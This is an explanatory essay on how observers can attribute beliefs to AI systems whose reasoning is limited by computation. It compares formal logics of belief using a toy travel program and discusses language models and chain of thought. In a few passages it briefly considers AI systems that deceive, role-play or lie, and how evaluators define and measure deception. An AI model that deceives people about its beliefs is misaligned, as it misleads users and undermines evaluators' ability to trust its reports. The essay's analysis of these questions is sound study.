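# Attributing beliefs to AI systems from their outputs when their reasoning is limited by computation

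## Why is it hard to tell what a system with limited computation believes?

An observer who attributes beliefs to an AI system usually relies on its outputs, meaning the answers it gives and the actions it takes. Those outputs depend on both the information the system holds and how much it can work out from that information before it has to answer, but the observer sees only the combined result.

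Suppose an observer asks a small travel program whether the bus will reach the station after nine, and it answers "yes". She asks whether Ana misses her train if the bus reaches the station after nine, and it answers "yes" again. Then she asks whether Ana misses her train, and it answers "I don't know", although "yes" follows in one step from its first two answers.

One can argue that the program believed at that moment that Ana would miss her train, since it had affirmed everything needed to conclude this. But it had never drawn the conclusion and would have done nothing to warn her, so one can also argue that it did not believe it.

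### A system with five stored formulas

This program's belief base, the finite set of statements and rules it stores before drawing any inference, contains five formulas: the statement p0 and the rules p0→p1, p1→p2, p2→p3 and p3→p4. The arrow means "if ... then". A derivation is a sequence of inference steps from the belief base to a conclusion. The program can take only one kind of step, modus ponens, which lets it add the "then" part of a rule when it has the "if" part.

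The program also has a budget, or resource bound, which limits the steps, time or memory it can use to complete a derivation. Here the limit is two rule applications. When asked about a statement, the program answers "yes" if the statement can be derived in at most two rule applications, and "I don't know" otherwise. It starts every question from the same five formulas and keeps nothing it derived for earlier questions.

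| Statement | Reading | Rule applications needed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | There is snow on the pass | 0 | "yes" |
| p1 | The bus takes the valley road | 1 | "yes" |
| p2 | The bus reaches the station after nine | 2 | "yes" |
| p3 | Ana misses her train | 3 | "I don't know" |
| p4 | Ana misses her interview | 4 | "I don't know" |

This explains the odd exchange at the start. The rule p2→p3 is in the belief base, so the program can affirm it without any inference. Affirming p2 takes all the steps the program is allowed, and for the next question it has to start again from the fact about snow. The observer needs only one step to reach p3 because she has written down the earlier answer. If she added p2 to the belief base, p3 would be one rule application away and p4 two, and the program would answer "yes" to both, even though it could already derive p2 before she added it.

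An observer cannot learn any of this from the words "I don't know". The program gives the same reply when asked whether the town museum opens on Mondays, even though its belief base implies that Ana misses her train and implies nothing about the museum.

Ordinary talk about belief does not distinguish four things that differ here. The first is what the system outputs, which depends on the questions it is asked. If nobody asks about the valley road, it outputs nothing about it. The second is the five formulas it has stored. The third is what it can derive within its budget, which is those five together with p1 and p2. The fourth is everything that follows from the stored formulas when computation is unlimited, which also includes p3, p4 and much more. The program's answers match what it can derive within its budget because its designer made it answer that way. A system that deceives or plays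 a role may give answers that match nothing it has stored or derived.

The program is a simpler version of the rule-based agents that the philosopher Mark Jago describes with a formal logic in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*. In his models, facts and rules both count as beliefs, and an agent gains exactly one new belief each time it fires a rule. One of his agents stores the facts that Jones has spent over 1000 and that an iBook and a pair of sunglasses are products. Under its rules, a customer who has spent over 1000 is a premium customer, and premium customers get ten per cent off any product. In the first cycle, the agent can conclude only that Jones is a premium customer. In the second, it can add either the conclusion that he gets the discount on the iBook or the conclusion that he gets it on the sunglasses. It has both conclusions by the end of the third.

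After two cycles the agent could have derived the iBook discount, but it may not have. Whether it has depends on its reasoning strategy, the order or preference by which a system chooses its next inference and what to keep in memory. The travel program never faces such a choice because it always has exactly one new conclusion to draw. Most systems do face it, and an observer who does not know how they choose will struggle to tell what they believe. Alechina and Logan (2010), in *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, show that when agents have limited computation and memory, nothing guarantees that they ascribe beliefs to one another correctly, even in the limit.

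### What the system has stored

Saying that a system believes exactly what it has stored raises two problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, dismisses as vacuous the corresponding proposal that a person's knowledge is simply a list of sentences, because a list doesn't explain how or why the person knows what is on it. The definition would also, awkwardly, imply that the travel program does not believe that the bus takes the valley road, because that statement is not among the five stored formulas, even though the program affirms it as readily as it affirms anything.

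What a system has stored still matters because it affects how the system's beliefs change when it learns something new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob. Both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. The two pairs of beliefs have the same logical consequences, so if both men reasoned perfectly, they would give the same answer to any question about the subsidy. Then they learn that the party will not support it. Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, while Bob now believes that she will not.

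Even a complete printout of the belief base would not be enough for an observer to tell what the system believes. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, point out that nobody can determine what knowledge a stored formalization provides, in the sense of conclusions available for guiding action, without specifying what sort of reasoning to expect. For example, with the same five formulas in its belief base, the program has no view about Ana's train on a budget of two but says "yes" to every line of the table on a budget of four.

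### What follows without limit

One could instead stipulate that a system believes everything its belief base implies. A set of beliefs has deductive closure if it contains everything derivable from it by given rules, so what the closure contains depends heavily on the rules. If the only rule is the travel program's single kind of step, closing the belief base adds only p1, p2, p3 and p4, for a total of nine formulas. Under classical logic the closure is infinite. It includes p0→p4 (if there is snow on the pass, Ana misses her interview) and the statement that if the bus does not take the valley road, there is no snow on the pass. The program could not derive either of these even in a million steps, because it can only produce the "then" part of a stored rule. A system may therefore miss a consequence because it runs out of steps or because it lacks the right kind of step, and the observer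 hears "I don't know" in both cases.

The dominant theory of how beliefs change treats an agent as logically omniscient, meaning that it believes every logical truth and every logical consequence of its beliefs. Formally, the set K of sentences that represent the agent's beliefs satisfies K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an "unrealistic idealization", which theorists keep because it simplifies the logic. The usual possible-worlds models of knowledge and belief also treat agents as logically omniscient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes excessive idealization of human reasoning as the main complaint against that approach.

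No actual reasoner comes close to knowing everything that follows from what it knows. As Aaronson observes, someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. He quotes Alan Turing's remark that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that all the consequences of a fact spring to mind together with the fact. Turing thought this assumption was useful but false, and he used it to explain why people suppose that machines can never surprise them.

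We can keep the closed set without claiming that anyone believes all of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi took the set to contain what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than the agent actually believes. A commitment is a consequence of a system's judgements that the system ought to accept unless it gives up one of those judgements, whether or not it has noticed the consequence. *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, a draft paper by Jago (2006), describes how this works between people. If you show someone that a conclusion she rejects follows from her own judgements, you expect her either to accept the conclusion or to withdraw one of the judgements. In this sense, the travel program is committed to believing that Ana will miss her train, but it has no commitment about the museum.

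Jago also wants a weaker notion of consequence than that of classical logic, one that keeps to relevant conclusions and tolerates some contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a program that stored both "there is snow on the pass" and "there is no snow on the pass" would be committed to the claims that the museum opens on Mondays and that it doesn't.

On Jago's account, an agent's commitments set an upper limit on what it believes, and the judgements it actually makes set a lower one. If the program's "yes" answers count as its judgements, p0, p1 and p2 lie at or below the lower limit, and p3 and p4 lie between the two. Jago argues against attributing every belief up to the upper limit. He imagines a chess player who could win by a particular series of moves, but who is short of time, can think only so many moves ahead, and loses. The winning moves followed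 from the rules and the position on the board, so an observer who credited him with all the consequences of what he knew would have wrongly predicted that he would play them. Jago concludes that we should not ascribe beliefs to agents if their cognitive limitations would prevent them from assenting to those beliefs. This principle rules out attributing to the travel program the belief that Ana misses her train.

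### Drawing the line at the budget

The remaining option is what the system can derive within its budget, which seems the natural place to draw the line for the travel program. The line is much harder to draw for a reasoner whose budget nobody has specified. Aaronson notes that no sharp boundary separates the facts a person knows right away from those she could know after significant thought. People can also be slow to recall facts they have stored. Most people have come across the fact that 91 is not prime but may need a while to recall it, while nearly anyone will agree at once that 83190 is not prime, though few have come across that fact before.

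A more serious difficulty, which Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is that a person's ability to answer a question can depend on how it is phrased. Someone asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 can probably confirm it quickly, for instance by working out 40² − 3². If she is asked for the prime factors of 1591, she probably cannot give them, even though the two answers carry the same information. Stalnaker's complaint is that we want to use what a person can answer to work out what she knows, including when nobody is asking, and here that evidence conflicts about whether she knows the prime factors.

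Aaronson suggests asking which whole families of questions a person can answer in a reasonable amount of time, instead of asking about single sentences. Someone may, without paradox, have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring. This approach explains the pattern of answers well enough, but it is less helpful to an observer who wants to know whether the system believes one particular sentence, such as the one about Ana's train.

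### Language models

It is harder to tell what a language model, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots, believes than what the travel program believes. Training produces a very large collection of numbers, the model's weights, which do not include a list of sentences that an observer could search for "there is snow on the pass". The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it runs once through a fixed sequence of layers, which is called a forward pass. A pass takes more arithmetic when the model has more text in front of it, but the number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, which limits how many steps the model can take in sequence before the next token. The travel program's limit of two rule applications is roughly analogous. Unlike the travel program, however, a language model can write a chain of thought, which is intermediate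 text that it produces before its answer and can use in producing it. Once it has written "so the bus gets in after nine", every later pass can start from that sentence, much as the travel program could start from p2 once the observer had typed it in. The same model may therefore say "I don't know" when it has to answer at once and "yes" after a page of working, and its computational budget depends partly on how long its user lets it write.

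It also becomes less clear whether a belief belongs to the model or to an instance of it. The model is the trained weights, and an instance is those weights together with a particular text in the context window, which holds what the model can draw on. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let models begin a chain of thought, split it into separate continuations, and compared the beliefs they inferred for instances along a common branch. These beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from those of the underlying model.

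### Lies, mistakes and sincere reports

Suppose Ana relied on the travel program and missed her train. Whether she can justifiably say it misled her depends on what it believed. If a system believes everything its belief base implies, the program believed she would miss the train, and its "I don't know" was a false report about its own state. If a system believes only what it can derive within its budget, "I don't know" was accurate, and as sincere as a program's reply can be. Now suppose the program had told her she would catch the train. On the first view, it said the opposite of what it believed, which looks like a lie. On the second, it was simply mistaken, because it had reached no conclusion about the train that its answer could contradict.

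Testing an AI system for dishonesty also requires assumptions about its beliefs, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the system believes. Smolin and Wilder remark that evaluators presume beliefs both when they define deception and when they measure it. For example, an evaluator who counts a wrong answer as a lie assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the system had worked out the right one.

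Some philosophers would object that a language model cannot report anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that these models lack the intentions that meaningful speech requires. If their outputs assert nothing, a user cannot gain knowledge from them in the way she gains it from a witness's testimony, though the paper allows that treating the outputs as if they had meaning often serves her well. If this objection is right, a model can neither lie nor report sincerely, but there is still a practical question of whether the system will act on a conclusion that its information supports. In Ana's case, the question is whether anything warns her before she boards the bus.

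## What do formal theories of belief say such a system believes?

To decide whether the travel program believes that Ana misses her train, logicians would give a truth condition for sentences of the form "a believes φ", where a is a person or machine and φ is a statement. A truth condition specifies exactly what must hold for a sentence to be true. An observer who accepts the condition and knows the relevant facts can calculate whether the program has the belief. The usual condition makes every system logically omniscient, and the other theories in this section change it in different ways to avoid this.

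### Possible worlds

The usual condition goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). A possible world is a complete way things could be, at which every statement is either true or false and the ordinary laws of logic hold. Some worlds are accessible to the system, meaning that any of them could be the actual one for all the system believes. The condition is:

*a believes φ at world w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible to a from w.*

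Such beliefs are closed under logical consequence. Suppose that a believes both φ and φ→ψ at w, and let v be any world accessible from w. By the condition, φ and φ→ψ are both true at v. The laws of logic hold at v, so ψ is true there too. This holds for every accessible world v, so a believes ψ. Logical truths are true at every world, so a believes all of them. If a statement ψ follows from a's beliefs φ1, ..., φn, then φ1→(φ2→ ... →(φn→ψ)) is a logical truth, so a believes it. Applying the first result n times shows that a believes ψ.

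We can apply the condition to the travel program using the statements p0 to p4 and m, the statement that the museum opens on Mondays. There are 64 ways to make these six statements true or false, and only two make all five stored formulas true. Both make p0 to p4 true, and they differ only on m. If these two are the accessible worlds, the program believes that Ana misses her train and her interview, and it has no belief about the museum. The condition therefore distinguishes the train from the museum, although the program answers "I don't know" about both, but it does not distinguish p4 from p0.

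This calculation used the belief base to decide which worlds are accessible, but Hintikka's condition doesn't require that. In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) objects that the usual approach doesn't explain where the accessible worlds come from. An observer given only a program has no accessibility relation to inspect.

### Situations in place of worlds

The computer scientist Hector Levesque introduced the distinction between explicit and implicit belief in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984). Levesque replaces possible worlds with situations, which may make a statement true, false, both or neither. A system explicitly believes φ if and only if every accessible situation makes φ true. It implicitly believes φ if and only if φ is true at every possible world that agrees with one of those situations.

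This change blocks modus ponens. Levesque's logic treats p0→p1 as "either not p0, or p1", so p0→p1 is true in any situation where p0 is false. If a situation makes p0 both true and false, then p0 and p0→p1 are both true there, even if p1 is not. If the accessible situations are all those that make the five stored formulas true, the program explicitly believes those five and none of p1 to p4. It implicitly believes everything it believed under the possible-worlds condition.

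Explicit beliefs are still closed under several other kinds of inference. As Lorini notes, a system that explicitly believes two statements also explicitly believes their conjunction. The program also explicitly believes "there is snow on the pass, or the museum opens on Mondays", because any situation that makes the first part true makes the whole true. It explicitly believes that if the bus does not take the valley road, there is no snow on the pass. The program can produce neither of these statements. Levesque's condition therefore fails to attribute p1, which the program affirms when asked, and attributes other beliefs that the program could never derive. Wooldridge, in *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers* (1995), objects more generally that logics of this kind still sometimes predict unreasonable deductive abilities.

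### Awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), keep ordinary possible worlds and add a filter. Each system has an awareness set, which is a set of formulas, and the condition for explicit belief has two parts:

*a explicitly believes φ at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible to a from w and φ is in a's awareness set at w.*

The first part alone defines implicit belief. With the same two accessible worlds as before, the program's explicit beliefs depend on its awareness set. If the set contains exactly the five stored formulas, those are its only explicit beliefs. Adding p1 and p2 makes its explicit beliefs match its "yes" answers, and adding p4 makes it explicitly believe that Ana misses her interview. Including m adds no explicit belief, because m is false at one of the accessible worlds. As it stands, the condition imposes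 no closure on explicit belief, since an awareness set may contain φ and φ→ψ but not ψ.

Economists usually give the awareness set more structure. Halpern and Pucella write in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that the standard economic models amount to assuming that an agent lacks certain basic concepts and is unaware of exactly the formulas that involve them. For example, someone thinking about the possible outcomes of a war may be unable even to contemplate some of them. On this version, an agent explicitly believes every consequence of its explicit beliefs that it can state in concepts it has. The travel program's rules mention the train and the interview, so the program would explicitly believe p3 and p4.

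A recent theory of ignorance leads to the same conclusion. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) count an agent as ignorant of whether φ is true if φ is true in some accessible worlds and false in others, or if the agent does not grasp what φ is about. They adapt an example of Stalnaker's about William III of England, who had a view on whether England could avoid war with France but no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France." Unlike Hintikka's condition, Kubyshkina and Petrolo's can distinguish the two sentences. But this doesn't help with Ana. If the program grasps the topics of its own rules, it is not ignorant of whether she misses her interview, since she misses it in both accessible worlds. The program still needs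 two more rule applications, and neither theory accounts for those.

One could limit the awareness set to what the program can work out in two steps. Fagin and Halpern say that awareness can be interpreted in several ways, one of which is that an agent is aware of a formula if it can compute the formula's truth within some time or space bound. Lorini counts this flexibility against the theory because it leaves "aware" without a settled meaning. Someone also has to work out what the program can compute before using the logic to determine what it believes.

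Fagin and Halpern also proposed a logic in which an agent has several frames of mind, each a set of worlds. As Lorini describes it, the agent explicitly believes a statement if it is true at every world in at least one frame, and implicitly believes it if it is true at every world that all the frames share. Suppose the travel program has one frame for each stored formula. It explicitly believes the five formulas and everything that follows from any one of them, but not p1, which follows only from two formulas together. An agent that believes a statement still believes every logically equivalent statement, so the program would believe statements it has no means of producing.

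### Impossible worlds and lists of formulas

Another way to avoid omniscience is to let the system consider impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail. Halpern and Pucella trace this approach to work by Rantala. An impossible world is a list of the formulas true there, which may be incomplete or contradictory. The condition for belief is still Hintikka's, but the accessible worlds may now include impossible ones. The proof of closure then fails at the step from φ and φ→ψ to ψ, because that step relied on the laws of logic holding at every accessible world.

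Halpern and Pucella use the example of Alice, who doesn't know whether a large number n is prime. Intuitively, she considers two worlds possible, one where n is prime and one where it isn't, though one of them is logically impossible. An awareness model would describe her with a single world and leave the answer out of her awareness set. Halpern and Pucella think the impossible-worlds model is closer to Alice's own view, and the awareness model is closer to the view of someone who already knows the answer.

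Choosing the impossible worlds is difficult. Halpern and Pucella suggest starting with every world that fits a rough description, then discarding those that a simple test rules out. The test might establish that 3 is prime, for instance, but not whether 2^24036583 − 1 is. With more resources, the test can rule out more worlds.

The recipe works well for the travel program. Each starting list contains the five stored formulas and, for each of p1, p2, p3, p4 and m, either the statement or its negation, which gives 32 lists. The test discards any list that contains the negation of something the program can derive in two rule applications. The eight remaining lists all contain p1 and p2 but disagree about p3, p4 and m. The program therefore believes the stored formulas together with p1 and p2, as its answers suggest. With a budget of four rule applications, only two lists remain, and they match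 the two possible worlds from before. The budget now affects which beliefs the recipe attributes to the program because the modeller has built it into the test.

The syntactic approach drops the worlds altogether as far as belief is concerned. It assigns a set of formulas directly to the system in each state, and its condition is:

*a believes φ in state s if and only if φ is in the set assigned to a in s.*

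This approach imposes no closure, so the travel program believes exactly the formulas one writes into the set, whether that is five formulas, seven, or only the statement about the museum. Fagin, Halpern and two colleagues argue in their textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* that this approach gives only a representation of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella repeat the point and add that it does not help anyone discover the properties of that knowledge.

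The other repairs have a similar problem. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that for any finite set of formulas there is a syntactic model, an awareness model and an impossible-worlds model in which the agent knows exactly the formulas in that set. So an observer who thinks the program believes p4 and one who thinks it believes only its stored formulas can each find a model that fits their view. Deciding between the two views requires explaining where the set of formulas, the awareness set or the impossible worlds came from.

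The theorem depends on allowing models in which the agent considers no ordinary world possible. If at least one ordinary world must be accessible, explicit beliefs in an awareness model must be consistent with one another, because they must all be true at that world. The approaches also differ when beliefs have degrees. In an awareness model, the probability of a formula depends only on the worlds, so if the program considers only our two worlds possible, Ana's missing her interview has probability 1, whether or not the program is aware of it. In an impossible-worlds model, the probability can be lower.

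### Reading beliefs from memory

In *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, vol. 627, 2010), Alechina and Logan derive the set of formulas a system believes from its memory. They describe the system's state as a finite number of memory locations, each holding one of finitely many values. A fixed mapping translates these values into statements about the world, each of which is a basic statement or its negation. The system's beliefs in a given state are the statements that the mapping yields from the current values.

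Their example is a location that stores the output of a temperature sensor, a whole number between −50 and 50. If the value is 20, the mapping yields the belief that the outside temperature is 20 °C. A coarser mapping could assign every value above 20 the belief that it is warm. The mapping doesn't change with the actual weather, so a sensor that reads 30 next to a hot exhaust pipe gives the system a false belief.

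Suppose the system has two sensors in different locations, and the mapping translates a value above 20 from either sensor as "it is warm" and any other value as "it is not warm".

| Sensor A | Sensor B | Beliefs about the weather |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | It is warm |
| 25 | 15 | It is warm; it is not warm |
| No value | 15 | It is not warm |
| No value | No value | None |

When the sensors read 25 and 15, the system has contradictory beliefs, because each reading produces its own belief and the definition does not require them to agree. Hintikka's condition handles this case badly because it implies that the system believes everything. No possible world makes both statements true, so no world is accessible, and every statement is then vacuously true "at every accessible world". On the grounded account, the system has two incompatible beliefs about the weather but none about the museum.

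Alechina and Logan add that whether there is a contradiction depends on what the program uses the values for. If it uses them as information about the sensors, the beliefs are "sensor A reads 25" and "sensor B reads 15", which are compatible. An observer who sees only the numbers in memory could not tell which translation is right.

Before anyone asks the travel program a question, its memory contains p0 and the four rules. The rules are not basic statements, so they do not count as beliefs in this version of the account, and the program believes only that there is snow on the pass. If it stores each conclusion as it works, a question about Ana's train leads it to believe p1 and then p2. It then runs out of steps and clears its memory for the next question, so it never believes p3. When it answers "yes" to the question whether the bus takes the valley road, it has acquired that belief while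 answering.

The method also applies to systems that store nothing resembling a sentence. Alechina and Logan mention an agent that simply reacts to its surroundings, which one might want to describe by saying that if it believes there is an obstacle to the left, it turns right. But which beliefs the method attributes depends on how the system's internal values are mapped to beliefs. A designer knows, for example, which location holds the temperature sensor's reading. Someone who has only the system's outputs knows neither the values nor the mapping, so the account gives her a definition of belief but no way to find out what the system believes.

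### Knowledge that is not in the system

Defenders of possible worlds use interpreted systems to answer the complaint that accessibility relations have no connection with real programs. In these models, each global state combines the local state of every agent with the state of the environment. An agent cannot distinguish two global states if its local state is the same in both. It knows φ if and only if φ is true in every global state it cannot distinguish from the current one. Raimondi and Lomuscio, among others, argue that these models are grounded in computation because local states can be the values of a program's variables.

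Alechina and Logan accept that this definition gives the right answer in simple cases. If a variable in an agent's memory has the value Paid, then the agent has paid in every global state with that local state, so it knows that it has paid. But they find the definition very roundabout. What the agent knows was supposed to depend on its own state, yet the definition requires someone to examine every other global state that contains the same local state.

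A more serious objection is that the definition also attributes knowledge the agent's state does not contain. Under this definition, the agent knows every logical truth. If it knows that it has paid, it also knows that it knows this, and so on. It may even know the future. If its local state occurs in only one global state, and that global state has only one possible successor, the agent knows everything that will be true next.

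Suppose a station's ticket barrier has a counter that shows 7 in only one global state of the model of the whole station, and Ana's train always leaves immediately after that state. By this standard, oddly, the barrier knows that the train is about to leave whenever the counter shows 7. The counter does carry this information in a reasonable sense, since someone who understood the whole station could infer it from the 7. This notion of knowledge is useful for analysing a network or a security protocol, but it is a poor guide to what the barrier will do, because no part of the barrier's program connects the number 7 with trains.

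### Where should the logical properties come from?

*Reasoning about Knowledge* objects that syntactic belief has no interesting logical properties. If a belief is just a formula in a set, then a system's believing φ and φ→ψ doesn't imply anything about whether it believes ψ. According to this objection, an account that supports no inferences about what anyone believes is hardly a theory of belief.

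Alechina and Logan reply that they intended this result. They argue that the logical properties of a system's beliefs should come from its architecture and program, and that a general logic of belief that fixed them in advance would misdescribe most systems. Their example is that closure under classical consequence fits the beliefs of a program that contains a full classical reasoner, but not those of a program that only checks whether a statement is in a database.

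Alechina and Logan also give an example in which much can be proved about the beliefs of an agent that makes no inferences. Their example is a vacuum-cleaning agent that stores its beliefs and goals as lists. If it sucks in room 2 with a charged battery, it comes to believe that room 2 is clean and that its battery is no longer charged. Alechina and Logan write facts like this as axioms, along with the principle that the agent has no goal that it believes it has achieved. Using automated theorem provers, they show that if the agent starts in room 1 with a charged battery and the goal of cleaning both rooms, it is guaranteed to believe that both rooms are clean after three runs of its program. It cleans one room, recharges in room 2 and cleans the other.

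I think this answers the objection for programs whose code is available. The conclusion about the agent's beliefs is interesting, and it follows from facts about this particular agent. The theorem concerns what the agent will believe. If the suction failed, the agent would still update its list and end up with a false belief. But an observer without the program has no axioms to start from and is left with an arbitrary set.

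### Belief bases

Lorini combines the two approaches by starting with belief bases and computing the accessible worlds from them. In his logic, a state consists of a belief base for each agent and a list of the basic statements that are true. There are three definitions:

- An agent explicitly believes α if and only if α is in its belief base.
- A state is an alternative for the agent if and only if everything in the agent's belief base is true in that state.
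- An agent implicitly believes φ if and only if φ is true in all its alternatives that fit the common ground, meaning the information that all the agents share.

Suppose Ana's belief base contains two statements: there is snow on the pass, and Ben explicitly believes there is snow on the pass. Ben's belief base contains only the first. It is common ground that if there is snow, the bus takes the valley road. Ana and Ben then both implicitly believe that the bus takes the valley road, and Ana implicitly believes that Ben implicitly believes it.

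The belief-base logic classes the travel program's five stored formulas as explicit beliefs and p1 to p4 as implicit ones. Explicit beliefs need not be closed under any rule, so a belief base may contain two statements without their conjunction, which Levesque's logic does not permit, or one statement without another that is logically equivalent to it. Implicit beliefs have the full closure of Hintikka's condition. The belief-base logic therefore has no category that contains p1 and p2 but not p3 and p4, although this is the distinction that matters to anyone who relies on the program's answers.

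Lorini proves that his logic can be translated into Fagin and Halpern's, with explicit belief becoming implicit belief plus awareness. His logic therefore expresses nothing new. Its advantage is that a modeller who knows the belief base and the common ground no longer has to invent an accessibility relation or an awareness set. Lorini and Song's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness* (2022) also computes awareness from the belief base. The 2020 journal version of Lorini's paper adds logics for agents with various kinds of insight into their own beliefs.

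Lorini's main logic also requires each agent to have at least one alternative, which rules out contradictory belief bases. The system with sensors reading 25 and 15 would have no alternatives, so the logic excludes it. Without the requirement, the system would implicitly believe everything.

### Closure functions

People often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents* (Gutsche, 2026) gives the example of someone who pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves the price of everything she buys. She spends €100 a year on purchases and believes that the subscription saves her money. But including the subscription she spends €220 a year, and without it she would have spent €200. She has all the figures but hasn't added them up, and it would be absurd to conclude from her contradictory beliefs that she believes everything.

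To describe such people, Gutsche keeps Lorini's belief bases and replaces the alternatives with a function Cn for each agent, which takes any set of formulas X and returns everything the agent can infer from X. The agent explicitly believes what is in its belief base B, and implicitly believes φ if and only if φ is in Cn(B). The function need not follow classical logic, and it may even include unsound inferences. Gutsche requires only that it be a closure function, which means that it has three properties:

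- Extensivity: X is contained in Cn(X), so the agent can infer anything it starts with.
- Idempotence: Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X), so applying the function again adds nothing.
- Monotonicity: if X is contained in Y, then Cn(X) is contained in Cn(Y), so extra information never removes a conclusion.

In Gutsche's formal example, Alice and Bob each classify restaurants by their own standards. Alice considers a certain restaurant cheap and believes that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She also believes that Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap, but she believes from experience that whatever Bob calls cheap is expensive by her standards. These beliefs are inconsistent, but Alice thinks about one question at a time. When she asks how she would classify the restaurant, she concludes that it is not expensive. When she asks how Bob would classify it, she concludes that he finds it cheap. She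 never uses the second conclusion to answer the first question, so she does not discover the conflict.

This works only if the restriction applies to modus ponens. Gutsche first describes Alice as free to use modus ponens and limited only in how she chains rules together, but two uses of modus ponens would take her from "cheap" to "Bob finds it cheap" and then to "expensive". Limiting her inferences to one question at a time prevents the second step.

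Gutsche also shows that the original condition is a theory of deductively complete agents. An agent is deductively complete if its implicit beliefs are closed under a full system of rules for the logic, including all propositional tautologies, modus ponens and the principle that explicit beliefs are also implicit ones. Possible-worlds models, which logicians call Kripke models, can describe any situation in which every agent is deductively complete, but they can't faithfully describe an agent that reasons less well, such as the travel program.

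Closure functions do not quite describe the program either. If Cn allows only modus ponens, Cn(B) contains p1 to p4 and leaves out the classical consequences that the program could never derive. This describes the program's rules better than any possible-worlds model does, but it still implies that the program implicitly believes Ana misses her interview, because Cn(B) includes everything derivable from B by modus ponens, however many steps the derivation takes.

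A closure function that leaves out the rule p2→p3 could stop at p2, so that Cn(B) contains exactly the statements to which the program answers "yes", but it would no longer match the program once the observer adds p2 to the belief base. The program then answers "yes" to p3 and p4 as well, while the closure stays the same. To see why, write B′ for the enlarged belief base. B is contained in B′, and B′ is contained in Cn(B), because p2 was already in Cn(B). By monotonicity, Cn(B) is contained in Cn(B′), which is contained in Cn(Cn(B)). By idempotence, Cn(Cn(B)) is just Cn(B), so Cn(B′) and Cn(B) are the same set. Adding something the agent could already infer therefore never changes the closure, though it can change the answers of a program with a budget. Gutsche remarks that one could replace closure functions with arbitrary functions, which would remove this obstacle and also the last general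 constraint on what the agent believes.

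## How much of what a system could derive does it already believe?

Closure functions cannot describe the travel program because applying one a second time adds nothing, but the program can derive more when given more steps. Several other accounts also tie belief to what a system can derive. They differ in whether they limit its rules, the algorithm that answers questions, the time it has had to reason, or the kinds of inference that count as effort.

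### Limiting the rules

Kurt Konolige's *A Deduction Model of Belief* (1986) describes a system by a base set of formulas and a set of inference rules, which may be too weak to derive everything that follows logically. The system believes φ if and only if it can derive φ from the base set by applying its rules finitely many times. The model fits a typical knowledge-based program, which stores symbolic statements and can draw only some of the inferences that follow from them.

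The travel program's base set is its five stored formulas, and its only rule is modus ponens. Deriving p4 takes four applications of that rule. Konolige's definition requires only that a derivation exist, so it implies that the program believes Ana misses her interview. It does not imply that the program believes that if the bus avoids the valley road, there is no snow on the pass, because modus ponens alone cannot produce that statement. The deduction model can therefore explain an "I don't know" that comes from lacking a rule, but not one that comes from running out of steps. Weakening the rules does not solve this, because without modus ponens the program would lose p1 and p2 as well as p3 and p4.

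### Limiting the algorithm

Halpern, Moses and Vardi's theory of algorithmic knowledge replaces the rules with whatever procedure the system uses to answer questions. As Soysal (2023) explains in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, the procedure takes a formula and the data in the system's current state, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The system believes φ if and only if the procedure returns "Yes" for φ. Knowledge also requires the procedure to be sound, meaning it returns "Yes" only for formulas true at every accessible world and "No" only for formulas false at one or more accessible worlds.

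The travel program is a procedure of this kind, with "I don't know" in place of "?", so it believes its five stored formulas along with p1 and p2. If the observer adds p2 to the belief base, the procedure also returns "Yes" for p3 and p4. Closure functions could not handle this case.

This works only because the program's procedure includes a limit of two rule applications, which the theory does not require. Soysal objects that, without such a limit, an agent may count as knowing something no matter how long it would take to compute. A baseball outfielder who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land does not yet believe that it will land there. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, replaces the particular algorithm with a deductive system. This gives the logic natural axioms, and its decision problem for a single agent is no harder than that of propositional logic.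 But if the deductive system is modus ponens, the travel program knows p4 again, as it did in Konolige's model.

Alechina and Logan point out that these theories treat the computation as instantaneous, and they ask when an observer can safely do so. It does no harm if a program only ever checks whether it believes a particular statement or its negation, and the observer has that belief right, because the program never uses the surplus beliefs. For other systems that answer questions or choose actions on the basis of their beliefs, they set two conditions:

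- The closure must follow the inference procedure that the system actually runs, so that the system really can derive whatever the observer attributes to it.
- The procedure must finish within a reasonably short time, and the observer must not need to know exactly when the system reaches each conclusion.

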